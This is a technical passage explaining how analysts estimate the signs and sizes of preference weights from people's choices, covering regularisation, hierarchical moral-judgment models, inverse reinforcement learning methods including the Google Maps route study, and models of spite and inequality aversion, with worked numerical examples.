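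Other penalties grow with the absolute size of a weight instead of its square, and these can set a weight to exactly zero. In the original survey, if the weight on damage is zero, the best weight on help is 0.22 and the model predicts 55.5 hectares of damage, whereas the landowners accepted 38. The gradient is therefore −17.5. If the penalty on the damage weight is more than 17.5 per unit, the weight stays at zero. That zero would mean only that the analyst required stronger evidence than the survey could provide, not that landowners ignore damage.

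Forbidding negative weights gives the same result, with best-fitting weights of 0.22 for help and 0 for damage. The constraint hides the aversion to damage and also distorts the weight on help, which falls by more than three-quarters because lowering it is now the only way to fit the many refusals. The model predicts that 55.5% of landowners will allow each road, instead of 73% for one and 38% for the other.

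Some published methods require weights to be non-negative. In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) assumed that the probability of a decision is proportional to its expected value. Since a probability can't be negative, they kept all values at or above zero. In artificial data on lung cancer treatment, successful surgery on a suitable patient received the highest possible value, 1.000, and outcomes in which the patient died averaged 0.134. The order is sensible, but a reader who took the sign literally would conclude that death was mildly desirable. In their survey on runaway trains, the outcomes were the survival of a friend, a pet and other characters, so few people would have given any of them a negative weight. An analyst who includes harms in such a model has to count them as harms avoided, which requires knowing in advance which outcomes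 are harms.

### When people differ

The council's analyst assumed that all the landowners had the same weights. Fitting each person's weights separately would avoid that assumption, but most people answer too few questions. For example, a session on the Moral Machine website has 13 dilemmas, which is too few to determine a weight for each of the 18 features that Kim and colleagues used to describe the dilemmas.

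A *hierarchical* model is a compromise. It assumes that each person has their own weights but that these are spread around the average of a group, and it estimates both levels at once. Suppose landowners' weights on damage average −1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between people. One landowner's few answers, taken alone, point to +0.5 with a standard error of 1. The model averages the two numbers in proportion to their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

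(4 × −1.5 + 1 × 0.5) / (4 + 1) = −1.1

The 95% interval runs from −1.98 to −0.22, so under the model this landowner very likely avoids damage, even though the estimate from her answers alone is +0.5. If she answers many more questions and that estimate stays at +0.5 but its standard error falls to 0.2, the model's estimate becomes +0.22.

If people's weights form a single cluster around −1.5, the model's estimate should override her first few answers. But if the group is mixed, with a minority of landowners who want the wetland drained, the model may give their weights the majority's sign until they have answered many questions.

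Kim and colleagues built such a model for the Moral Machine on top of their weighted sum of features. They described each outcome as a list of 24 counts, Θ, covering the characters and details such as how many pedestrians were crossing on a red light. They multiplied Θ by A, an 18-by-24 matrix of zeros and ones, to get counts of 18 features. With feature weights w, the value of an outcome is w · AΘ.

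Each respondent's weights, wᵢ, come from a normal distribution around the group's weights, w_g:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ)

The matrix Σ describes how much each feature's weight varies between people and how the weights vary together. Kim and colleagues give the example of a culture that values infants highly and so probably also values pregnant women highly. If such a link holds between individuals, the model can use someone's answers about infants to estimate their weight for pregnancy when their other answers provide little information about it. The group's weights have their own prior, centred on zero, so positive and negative weights are equally likely before any data are included.

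As an illustration, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 answers from 99 Danish respondents. They estimated weights for the group and for each person, and showed three respondents whose weights differed noticeably.

To test the model, they randomly selected 10,000 respondents who had completed at least one session. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Its accuracy improved as the sample grew. A model fitted to each person separately did not improve, because it made no use of other people's answers. The hierarchical model also beat models that gave everyone the same weights, so both people's differences and what they had in common helped predict their answers.

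Response times offered another check, because the model had not used them. In 22,451 answers from 1,727 Americans, Kim and colleagues found that people answered faster when the model's predicted probability was farther from 50%. This suggests that the fitted values reflect how hard a dilemma is, as well as which option people pick, but it does not prove that any particular weight has the right sign.

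### How much depends on the prior

*Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) refitted the hierarchical model to Faulhaber and colleagues' driving data, using six features such as "elderly", "kneeling" and "self-preservation". The model predicted 82% of decisions and did better than one with no group structure. But Sivill doubted that people's moral weights cluster tightly around a group average, as the original priors assumed. The model predicted choices significantly better with a prior that allowed a wider spread, and also with weaker restrictions on how the weights could vary together.

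Sivill also tried using the drivers' stated principles. The drivers had rated statements such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others" from one to seven, and Sivill centred each driver's prior halfway between the group's weights and that driver's ratings. This gave the highest accuracy, 85.5%, although the results varied a lot between subsets of the data. On a scale from one to seven, even strong disagreement is a positive number, so the ratings will pull negative weights upwards unless the analyst recentres them.

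Adding features does not always improve accuracy. When Sivill applied the model to a more varied set of 20 dilemmas, on subjects from coma patients to bear attacks, accuracy rose up to about seven features and then fell. With eleven features, the fitting procedure did not converge.

### Which weights come out negative

Kim and colleagues plotted the Danish group's weights but did not discuss their signs. A later study of self-driving cars, *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), reports negative weights, but interpreting them requires close attention to the questions. The researchers recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, mostly students, and removed two who failed attention checks. Each person answered 24 questions, choosing one of two actions by the car or neither. The actions differed in features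 such as injury, legality and environmental harm, and each level of a feature had its own weight. The researchers fitted one model to questions about serious harm and another to questions about minor or no harm.

Breaking the law had negative weights in both models. The weight for a severe violation was −1.87 when the harm was serious and −0.99 when it was not. The weights for high environmental damage were also negative, at −0.60 and −1.00 respectively. The −0.60 is less certain. Its reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval from about −1.12 to −0.08, which may be too narrow because the model treats 837 answers from 87 people as independent.

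In the questions about serious harm, death had a weight of −0.70 and severe injury had a weight of +0.46. The positive weight probably reflects an arbitrary zero point rather than a desire for the car to injure someone. Every action in those questions caused either a severe injury or a death, and the model also had a constant for choosing each action, which can offset any amount added to both harm weights. The data therefore determine only the gap of 1.15 between the two weights, which means that people preferred injury to death. The negative weights on psychological harm in the same questions have the same problem, since that harm was always either moderate or severe.

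The models predicted 63.8% of choices correctly on data held back from the fit. Even an analyst who knew the landowners' weights exactly could do little better with the council's survey. The best guess is that everyone allows the harmless road and refuses the damaging one, which is right for 73 + 62 = 135 of the 200 landowners, or 67.5%. When people's choices are noisy, even correct weights can give low accuracy, so comparing predicted and observed shares for each kind of question is a better test.

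### Describing preferences and judging them

Even if the Danish weights were estimated perfectly, a car that followed them would do what Danish respondents would choose, which may not be right. Kim (a different Kim), Donaldson and Hooker (2019) make this objection to the Moral Machine model in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, arguing that no description of what people prefer can, on its own, establish what anyone ought to do. If a culture values the members of a minority less, an accurate model will give them lower weights, and a car that uses the model will put them at greater risk.

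The designers of the Moral Machine did not include race among the characters, so this bias cannot appear in the results. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reply that leaving race out was itself an ethical choice. It makes the weights a less accurate picture of the culture and leaves the remaining preferences ethically unassessed. They also reject the simple fix of adding a rule that machines should follow observed preferences, because people regularly behave in ways that nobody should copy.

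The obvious reply is that the model was meant to describe people. Kim and colleagues say their goal is to make the model's trade-offs reflect those that people make, and Kim, Donaldson and Hooker accept that summarising preferences involves no fallacy. This is a good defence of the weights but a weaker one of using them in a car, and Kim and colleagues' statement of aims also presents the work as a model for building moral autonomous vehicles. The objection applies more strongly to Gros and colleagues, because they call their fitted model an "ethical goal function" and treat their mostly student sample as moral representatives of society.

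Kim and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They leave open how to combine different people's weights into a decision, and say that an AI system needs to recognise when people act on socially inappropriate values and when they have made a mistake. The fitted weights cannot show which is the case. A weight of −1.48 per hectare measures how strongly landowners avoid damaging the wetland, and it would be the same whether their reasons were good or bad.

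## Fitting weights to sequences of decisions

Each landowner in the council's survey made one decision, and the analyst could list all its consequences. But a person walking through a park makes a series of decisions, and each turn changes which turns are possible next. An analyst who considers only each action's immediate consequences can get the weights badly wrong.

Suppose a park has two sites where a short path crosses a flowerbed. Each short path has 2 steps, the first of which lands in the flowerbed. At site one, the path round the flowerbed has 4 steps, and 90 of 100 walkers take it. At site two, the path round has 8 steps, and 60 of 100 walkers take it.

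If the analyst considers only the first step, the two paths differ only in whether they enter the flowerbed. Across both sites, 150 of 200 walkers avoid it, so the weight on the flowerbed would be −ln(150 / 50) = −1.10. This weight predicts that 75% of walkers go round at each site, which is too few at site one and too many at site two. The analyst also can't learn from first steps how much people mind walking, because every path begins with one step.

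Comparing whole paths solves both problems. Assume that all the walkers have the same weights, that β = 1 and that nobody discounts the next few seconds. The probability of a path is then proportional to exp(w · f), where f counts everything along it. The log odds of going round are the difference between the two paths' values:

Site one: 4w(step) − [2w(step) + w(bed)] = 2w(step) − w(bed) = ln(90 / 10) = 2.20

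Site two: 8w(step) − [2w(step) + w(bed)] = 6w(step) − w(bed) = ln(60 / 40) = 0.41

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 4w(step) = −1.79. The weights are therefore −0.45 per step and −3.09 for the flowerbed, so walkers will take up to about seven extra steps to avoid it. The first-step analysis estimated their dislike of the flowerbed at only about a third of this strength.

| Path | w · f | exp(w · f) | Predicted walkers | Steps | Crossings |
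|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site one, across | −3.99 | 0.0185 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Site one, round | −1.79 | 0.1667 | 90 | 360 | 0 |
| Site two, across | −3.99 | 0.0185 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Site two, round | −3.58 | 0.0278 | 60 | 480 | 0 |

The model predicts 940 steps and 50 crossings, exactly as observed. With two weights and two sites, the match was guaranteed, so it is no evidence that the model is right. A third site would test the model, which predicts that 20% of walkers there would take the way round if it had 12 steps.

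One site would not have been enough, because everyone who avoids the flowerbed at site one also walks two extra steps. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in a simulated road network, where correlations between moral values make it harder to learn how much weight a traveller gives each one.

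### Methods that assume the best choice

The first IRL methods assumed that the person always takes the best available action. Ng and Russell turned this assumption into a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve reliably. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate it in a form that takes about 30 lines of code. It has three steps:

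1. Take the person's action in each state as given. If r lists the reward of each state and P* contains the probabilities of moving between states under those actions, the values of the states are v = (I − δP*)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix.
2. Require that no other action leads to a better state on average. If Pₐ contains the probabilities of moving under action a, this means (P* − Pₐ)v ≥ 0 for every a.
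3. Among the rewards that pass, choose those with the largest total gap between the person's action and the next best one, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute sizes. A cap on each reward stops the gap from growing forever.

The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. In a test on a 16-by-16 grid, Zhu and colleagues recovered a reward function in 1.65 seconds. The best action under this function matched the true best action in 94% of the squares.

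But this method can easily get signs wrong. It needs one best action per state, so the analyst would have to treat both 90% and 60% as "go round". Applied to the two weights, with each capped between −1 and +1, the third step would maximise

[2w(step) − w(bed)] + [6w(step) − w(bed)] = 8w(step) − 2w(bed)

With a small penalty, the fitted weights are +1 per step and −1 for the flowerbed, which would imply that people enjoy the extra walking. If λ is between 2 and 8, the weights are +1 per step and 0 for the flowerbed, and above 8 both are zero. All of these answers are consistent with the rounded data, so the choice among them depends only on the penalty. An analyst who is sure that nobody walks for pleasure here can forbid a positive weight on steps, but the sign is then assumed rather than inferred from the data.

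Inconsistent behaviour causes another problem. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a snake in a video game that chases one reward after another. If the analyst assumes a single fixed goal, the snake's moves contradict each other and the programme is likely to return zero for every state. To fix this, they split the record wherever the goal changes and fit a separate reward function to each part. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) add that the programme needs a good estimate of the best action in every state, which is hard to get for states the person rarely visits.

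Abbeel and Ng avoided some of these difficulties by aiming to match the expert's results instead of recovering the expert's weights. Their method finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on a list by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. It stops when some mixture of the listed policies has nearly the same feature counts as the expert. Since a policy's value is w · f, equal feature counts mean equal value whatever the true weights are. At site one, a robot that goes round nine times in ten matches the walkers' averages of 3.8 steps and 0.1 crossings, so it does as well as they do under their own weights, even if its designer never learns those weights.

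Nathan Ratliff and colleagues refined the margin idea in 2006 by requiring the observed path to outscore other paths by more when they differ more from it. Their method takes little computation because each round only requires finding the best path. But Rawat and Rust explain that margin methods treat the demonstrated path as clearly the best, while real demonstrations are noisy. If the ten walkers who crossed the flowerbed at site one and the ninety who went round it share the same weights, they cannot all have taken the best path.

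### The soft Bellman equation

The path formula allows for noise, but it requires a sum over all possible paths. Even a street grid of ten blocks by ten has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners, and many more that are slightly longer. Analysts can work with a sample of routes, but Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that this can bias the weights unless the analyst corrects for how the routes were sampled.

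The alternative is to work through the junctions, of which that grid has only 121. With β = 1, three equations describe the choice at each one:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × expected V(next state)

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

P(a in s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first two together are the *soft Bellman equation*. An ordinary Bellman equation sets a state's value to that of its best action. Here V is a "soft" maximum, which is always a little higher than the best Q because the other actions also contribute to it.

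The calculation runs backwards from the destination. At site one, going round has a Q of −1.79 and crossing has a Q of −3.99. The value of the fork is ln(0.1667 + 0.0185) = −1.69, so the probability of going round is exp(−1.79 + 1.69) = 0.90, as before.

Suppose that the last two steps of the way round can pass a pond on either side. Reaching the pond used to be worth −0.90, the cost of two more steps. With two paths from there, it is worth ln(2 × exp(−0.90)) = −0.20. The odds of going round double from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, so the model now predicts that 95% of walkers will go round. This increase is reasonable if each side sometimes has an attraction the analyst can't see, such as shade. If the two sides are identical, the model is wrongly counting one option as two, as it would if it counted a road twice because two contractors could build it.

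For larger networks, the computer starts with a guess for every Q and applies the equations in repeated sweeps. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the solution is unique when δ is below 1, and that each sweep multiplies the largest error by δ or less. At δ = 0.9, 44 sweeps reduce the error to 1% of its original size. At δ = 0.99, the same reduction can take 459 sweeps.

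### Maximum causal entropy

Brian Ziebart and colleagues built the most widely used IRL method on these equations. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives it in two ways. In the first, the analyst considers the policies that match the feature counts in the data and picks the one with the highest *causal entropy*, meaning the one whose actions are most random given what the person knows at the time. That policy satisfies the soft Bellman equation, and the weights are the multipliers that enforce the match. In the second, the analyst assumes that people choose according to the soft Bellman equation and finds the weights that maximise the likelihood of their actions. Both lead to the same weights if the reward is a weighted sum and there is plenty of data.

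The fitting procedure repeats four steps:

1. Choose trial weights.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation to get the probability of each action.
3. Follow those probabilities forward from the start to get the expected feature counts.
4. Change the weights in proportion to the observed counts minus the expected counts.

The difference in step 4 is the gradient of the log-likelihood, as it was for one-off choices. If both weights start at zero, the model predicts that half the walkers go round at each site, for a total of 800 steps and 100 flowerbed crossings. The walkers made 940 steps and 50 crossings, so the gradient is +140 for steps and −50 for crossings. The weight on steps therefore becomes positive at first, as the landowners' weight on damage did under a strong penalty, and an analyst who stops too early can report the wrong sign. An analyst who leaves crossings out of the model will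 get +0.15 per step however long the search runs.

The word "causal" matters when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a driver can take a safe road worth −1 or a shortcut over a bridge that is equally likely to be open or closed. The shortcut is worth 0 if the bridge is open and −10 if it is closed, or −5 on average, so the soft Bellman equation predicts that about 2% of drivers take it. Ziebart and colleagues' first version, from 2008, was designed for actions whose results are certain. One way to extend it is to multiply exp(w · f) for each path by the probability of the events along it. The shortcut then scores 0.5 with the bridge open and almost nothing with it closed, while the safe road scores 0.37. The formula therefore predicts that 58% of drivers take the shortcut, as if they could decide whether the bridge will be open. Gleave and Toyer warn against this extension because it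 implies that people seek risks.

Feature matching and maximum likelihood can also give different weights when results depend on chance. Suppose the bridge is closed on one day in ten, but happened to be closed on three of the ten days in the data. Feature matching compares the drivers' actual detours with the number expected at one closure in ten, so it partly attributes the extra detours to a liking for detours. Maximum likelihood avoids this error because it uses only the probability of each turn given the driver's situation. But *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that maximum likelihood is generally not a convex problem when results are uncertain, so a search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Feature matching is still convex in this case. The two methods are equivalent with unlimited data, or when each action has a certain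 result.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that, for rewards that are weighted sums, the feature-matching version's squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed paths, so four times as many paths halve the typical error. When the model is correct and each action has only one possible result, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. However, their measure of error gives little importance to errors that barely affect behaviour. If all the data came from site one, the guarantee would cover the combination 2w(step) − w(bed) but neither weight separately.

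In the park, the usual 95% intervals are −0.64 to −0.26 for a step and −4.09 to −2.09 for the flowerbed, so both weights are clearly negative. With ten walkers per site and the same shares, the intervals widen to −1.05 to +0.16 and −6.26 to +0.07, and both include zero.

### Bayesian IRL

Intervals like these assume that the uncertainty is symmetric, which is a poor approximation for ten walkers. Bayesian IRL instead calculates how plausible each set of weights is, given the data and a prior. With a uniform prior and ten walkers per site, the probability that steps have a negative weight is about 96%, and the probability that the flowerbed does is over 99%.

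For larger problems, a computer draws a sample of plausible reward functions. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's simplest procedure, it draws a candidate reward function and a value for the consistency parameter from the prior, then calculates the resulting policy and how probable the observed actions are under it. If the actions are more probable under the candidate than under the current reward function, the candidate replaces the current one. If they are half as probable, it does so half the time. After many rounds, the share of rounds that end with a negative weight on flowerbeds estimates the probability that people avoid them.

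This approach can also separate a person's preferences from their mistakes. In simulations, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used the inferred preferences to find policies that served the demonstrator's true preferences significantly better than the demonstrator's own behaviour did. As with the landowner's choices, this works only if the apparent mistakes really are mistakes and not responses to something the analyst can't see.

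Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's original 2007 version applies the softmax rule to ordinary Bellman values. It therefore assumes that people choose imperfectly now but will choose perfectly from the next step on. Rawat and Rust point out that this favours paths with few branches. If three paths are equally good and two of them share a first turn, the original version predicts shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, whereas the soft Bellman equation predicts a third each.

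The main drawback of Bayesian IRL is that it is slow, because it has to solve the whole decision problem again for each candidate reward function. In 2022 Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments. Searching for only the most probable reward function is much faster, but it doesn't produce the probabilities that are the reason for using the method.

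### The economists' estimators

John Rust's *nested fixed point* algorithm is maximum likelihood with one calculation inside another. The outer calculation tries different weights, and the inner one solves the soft Bellman equation for each set of weights. Apart from the vocabulary, this is close to the maximum causal entropy procedure, though economists usually solve the inner problem with Newton's method. Newton's method takes few rounds even when δ is close to 1, but the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states, so ten times as many states can take a thousand times as long. The algorithm also uses the data efficiently and provides standard errors.

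In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving the problem again for every trial set of weights. Their *conditional choice probability* estimator starts from how often people take each action in each state. Those frequencies reflect what people expect to happen later. At the pond, half the walkers pass on each side, and −ln(0.5) = 0.69 is the average unseen benefit of the side they choose. The second way round raised the pond's value by the same amount in the soft Bellman equation, but here the amount is calculated directly from the observed choices.

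The analyst then uses the observed frequencies to calculate the average feature counts that follow each action. These counts replace the immediate outcomes in an ordinary softmax fit. Rawat and Rust explain that with K features, the analyst solves only K + 1 sets of linear equations, once, before searching for the weights.

The method is faster but less precise. If only four walkers reach the pond and all of them pass on the left, the estimated benefit of the second way round is −ln(1) = 0. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira reduced this problem in 2002 by using the fitted weights to recalculate the choice probabilities and then fitting again. If repeating these steps converges, it gives the same answer as the nested fixed point algorithm and is usually faster. Rawat and Rust also mention a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the inner calculation and reportedly makes estimation up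 to a thousand times faster.

All these estimators require the probability that each action leads to each state. When these probabilities are too complicated to model, *model-free* methods learn from the observed moves directly. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt combined this idea with Hotz and Miller's estimator in 2025. They expect the combined estimator to be less precise than the nested fixed point algorithm if the analyst has a simple and correct formula for what follows each action, but better if the formula needs many parameters. Model-free methods still assume that people's expectations match what happens. They are also poorly suited to predicting behaviour after a change in what actions lead to, such as a new one-way system, because no moves have been observed under the new conditions.

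### Choosing a method

| Situation | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A nearly perfect expert, and a machine that only has to behave as well | Margin or feature matching | The weights may have the wrong signs |
| A small map with known results of actions, where the weights need error bars | Nested fixed point or maximum causal entropy | Solves the whole problem for each trial |
| Few observations and some prior knowledge | Bayesian IRL | Slow, and the prior matters |
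| Many observations of every state | Conditional choice probability | Noisy where people rarely go |
| Many observations, but unknown results of actions | Model-free methods | Cannot predict the effect of changing those results |

Until recently, an analyst who wanted reliable error bars had to use a simple reward function. If the true preferences didn't fit its formula, the error bars were misleading. Neural networks can represent much more complicated preferences but generally don't provide valid error bars. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (revised November 2026) offers a way to represent complicated preferences and still get valid error bars for some questions.

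The method treats the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. At site one these logarithms are ln(0.9) = −0.11 for going round and ln(0.1) = −2.30 for crossing. The difference is 2.20, the same as the difference between the two paths' values under the fitted weights. So the analyst can estimate how much better one policy is than another without first finding the weights, even though other reward functions would explain the choices equally well. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses flexible machine-learning models to estimate the probabilities, corrects for the errors they introduce, and gives confidence intervals that are valid for large samples. Every action must have some chance of occurring in every state, and the analyst must know δ. To tell how much of the 2.20 is due to the flowerbed and how much to the extra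 steps, the analyst still needs a second site and a formula that links the two sites.

### The Google Maps study

The largest published application of IRL is a study of the routes that people drive. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 110 million trips through a road network with 200 million states. The largest version has 360 million parameters, and training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

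They learned rewards instead of a policy because a policy has to specify what to do at every junction for every possible destination. A reward function gives each piece of road one value, which the company can calculate in advance and store. When someone asks for directions, an ordinary route search finds the path with the highest total reward.

To save time, Barnes and colleagues combined two of the earlier approaches. Their algorithm uses the soft Bellman equation for the first few steps from each point on the observed route, then assumes the driver follows the single best path. Setting the number of initial steps to zero gives a margin method, setting it to one gives Bayesian IRL, and removing the limit gives maximum entropy. Ten steps worked best, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that drivers may plan in a similar way, comparing nearby options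 carefully and simplifying the rest of the journey.

They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. Worldwide, the best hand-tuned model got 42.8% of car routes right and the new one got 49.6%, which they report as a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they could test only in nine urban areas, the figure rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

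The algorithm had less effect than the reward function. In the same nine areas, with the most detailed reward function, the margin method predicted 46.8% of car routes, Bayesian IRL 49.9%, maximum entropy 50.1% and the new algorithm 50.3%. With a simple weighted sum of road features, the new algorithm predicted 45.5%. The new algorithm's small lead over maximum entropy is uncertain, because the researchers counted differences as significant at p-values up to 0.122 instead of the usual 0.05.

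Most of the 360 million parameters are adjustments to individual road segments. They help predict journeys on existing roads, but a newly built road would have no adjustment of its own. All the trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers may simply have followed its suggestions, in which case the data partly reflect Google's earlier model.

The study is also weak evidence about the signs of weights, because the researchers required every reward to be zero or negative. Some limit of this kind is hard to avoid in a network with loops and no discounting. If every junction offers three ways on, the number of possible paths roughly triples with each step, so the reward per step has to be below about −ln(3) = −1.10. Otherwise the endless detours outweigh the direct routes and the maximum entropy calculation breaks down. The walkers' −0.45 per step would be too close to zero.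 Barnes and colleagues saw such failures when rewards approached zero, and had to choose starting values and learning rates carefully to avoid them.

One of their examples, from Nottingham, does include a positive reward. The map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed, so the model started with a large penalty for using the road. Drivers used it anyway, and training added a large positive reward to it. This reward corrected the map error, so it doesn't show that drivers like using that road.

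## Negative weights on other people's payoffs

A driver who picks a route mostly affects her own journey. When a choice also changes what someone else gets, a negative weight can mean that the chooser wants the other person to have less. The simplest model that allows for this adds the other person's payoff, y, to the chooser's own payoff, x:

u = x + w_other × y

*Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* (Espín, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula and infers the motive from the sign of the weight. A positive weight indicates altruism, zero indicates indifference, and a negative weight indicates spite. The size of the weight is the most someone would pay, per dollar, to change the other person's payoff. Someone with a weight of +0.25 would pay up to 25 cents to give the other person a dollar, and someone with −0.25 would pay up to 25 cents to take a dollar away.

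### Two motives for the same choice

Suppose the landowner can choose between two deals with her neighbour, (8, 8) and (10, 16), where her own payoff comes first. She takes (8, 8), giving up 2 to stop him from getting 8 more. In the simplest model this means

8 + 8w > 10 + 16w, so w < −0.25

But she may have nothing against her neighbour's gain and only dislike having less than he does. If each unit of the gap lowers the value she places on an outcome by a, then (10, 16) is worth 10 − 6a to her, and she prefers (8, 8) if a is more than one third. More choices between options that leave her behind or level would not distinguish the two motives, because her value for such options is x − a(y − x) = (1 + a)x − ay, which ranks them exactly as x − [a / (1 + a)]y does. For example, a = ⅓ predicts the same choices as a weight of −¼ on his payoff.

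They come apart when she is ahead. Suppose she can now choose between (10, 10) and (10, 6), so that lowering her neighbour's payoff costs her nothing:

| Motive | Value of (10, 10) | Value of (10, 6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant spite, w = −0.3 | 7 | 8.2 | (10, 6) |
| Inequality aversion, at 0.4 per unit behind and 0.2 per unit ahead | 10 | 9.2 | (10, 10) |
| Dislike of being behind only, at 0.4 per unit | 10 | 10 | Either |

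All three would have taken (8, 8) over (10, 16). Indifference is the hardest to detect because a single choice always looks like a preference. It shows up only as a roughly even split over repeated choices.

In *The cognitive basis of social behavior*, Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González (2015) gave 150 American students similar choices. When the options were (2, 2) and (3, 5), 31% took (2, 2). Under constant spite, that choice requires a weight below −⅓. Anyone with such a weight would also take (2, 1) over (2, 2), but only 14% did. Constant spite can therefore explain fewer than half of the refusals of (3, 5), unless many students answered carelessly.

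### Separate weights when ahead and behind

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model that puts a separate price on each kind of gap:

u = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0)

Here a measures envy, the dislike of being behind, and b measures guilt, the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that a ≥ b ≥ 0, which excludes people who are glad when a richer person gains and people who enjoy being better off than others. Kazinka, Vilares and MacDonald (2022), in *A Computational Model of Non-optimal Suspiciousness in the Minnesota Trust Game*, report that Fehr and Schmidt thought people who enjoy being better off probably existed but would have little effect on the outcomes of their games. Leaving such people out is reasonable in a theory of game outcomes, but a measurement of motives should include them. Otherwise, a landowner who takes (10, 6) would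 get b = 0 and look indifferent.

Corgnet and colleagues dropped these limits, and so did Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, who wrote the model in terms of weights on the other person's payoff:

u = (1 − w)x + wy

The weight w takes one value, w_behind, when x < y and another, w_ahead, when x > y. Their signs separate the motives:

| w_behind | w_ahead | Motive |
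|---|---|---|
| + | + | Altruism |
| − | + | Inequality aversion |
| − | 0 | Dislike of being behind only |
| − | − | Spite |
| + | − | Liking for inequality, which is rare |

Both models call the first parameter α, but someone who dislikes being behind has a positive α in Fehr and Schmidt's model and a negative one in Bruhin and colleagues'. The weights on x and y add to one here, so the price of changing the other person's payoff by a dollar is w / (1 − w). A w_behind of −⅓ gives −0.25, the same threshold as before.

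### The Zurich experiment

Bruhin and colleagues recruited 200 students in Zurich in February 2010, and 174 came back three months later. In each session, the students faced the same 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. The researchers excluded 14 students who had switched back and forth as the price of helping rose, leaving 160 students and 18,720 choices per session. Each student received the payoffs from three randomly drawn decisions, and average earnings were over 50 Swiss francs per session.

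In 39 of the choices, the partner did nothing. The student was behind under both options in a third of these, ahead under both in another third, and behind under one and ahead under the other in the rest. The choices varied in how many points the student had to give up for each point of change in the partner's payoff. For example, a student who gives up one point to give the partner one point must have a weight above 0.5. In many choices the student had to give up relatively little, so that even weights close to zero would show.

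The other 78 choices offered the same options after a kind or unkind move by the partner. In one, the partner could have taken (550, 530), with the student's payoff first, but instead let the student choose between (1050, 270) and (690, 390). That was kind because both options gave the student more and the partner less than (550, 530). The model adds one term that changes w after a kind move and another that changes it after an unkind one.

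With one set of weights for all the students, the weight on the partner's payoff in February was 0.083 when the student was behind (w_behind) and 0.261 when the student was ahead (w_ahead). The typical student would pay about 10 cents to give the partner a dollar if the student was behind, and about 33 cents if the student was ahead. Kindness from the partner raised the weight by 0.072 and unkindness lowered it by 0.042, so the division of the money mattered more than the partner's behaviour.

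Since both weights are positive, this model treats every choice that hurts the partner as an error. Yet at some prices up to 20% of students paid to reduce the partner's payoff, mostly when they were behind. Errors would be unlikely to fall in the same direction this often, which suggests that a minority had a negative weight.

### How an average hides opposite signs

Suppose 100 people each answer five questions about whether a stranger should get 4 more units, with their own payoffs unchanged. Half are altruists, with a weight of +0.5 on the stranger's payoff, and half are spiteful, with a weight of −0.5, so the extra units are worth +2 or −2 to them. At a consistency parameter of 1, the altruists say yes 88% of the time and the spiteful people 12%. Overall, half the answers are yes, so the best single weight is exactly zero, and an analyst who relied on it would wrongly conclude that nobody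 cares about the stranger's payoff.

The difference shows in how each person's answers hang together:

| Times a person agrees, out of five | If everyone's weight is zero | If half have +0.5 and half −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None or all | 6% | 53% |
| One or four | 31% | 36% |
| Two or three | 63% | 11% |

A *finite mixture model* uses this pattern. It assumes that the population consists of K groups, each with its own weights, and that the analyst doesn't know who belongs to which. If group k makes up a share πₖ of the population, the probability of person i's answers is

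Pᵢ = Σₖ πₖ × P(i's answers, given group k's weights)

The analyst fits each group's share and weights by maximum likelihood. A common procedure starts with a guess at both and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. It then refits each group's weights, counting each person in proportion to that probability, and repeats. In the example, someone who agrees four times out of five is about 400 times as likely to be an altruist as to be spiteful, compared with about seven times for someone who agrees three times. A hierarchical model with a single cluster would instead pull the estimated weights of a small spiteful minority towards the majority's sign.

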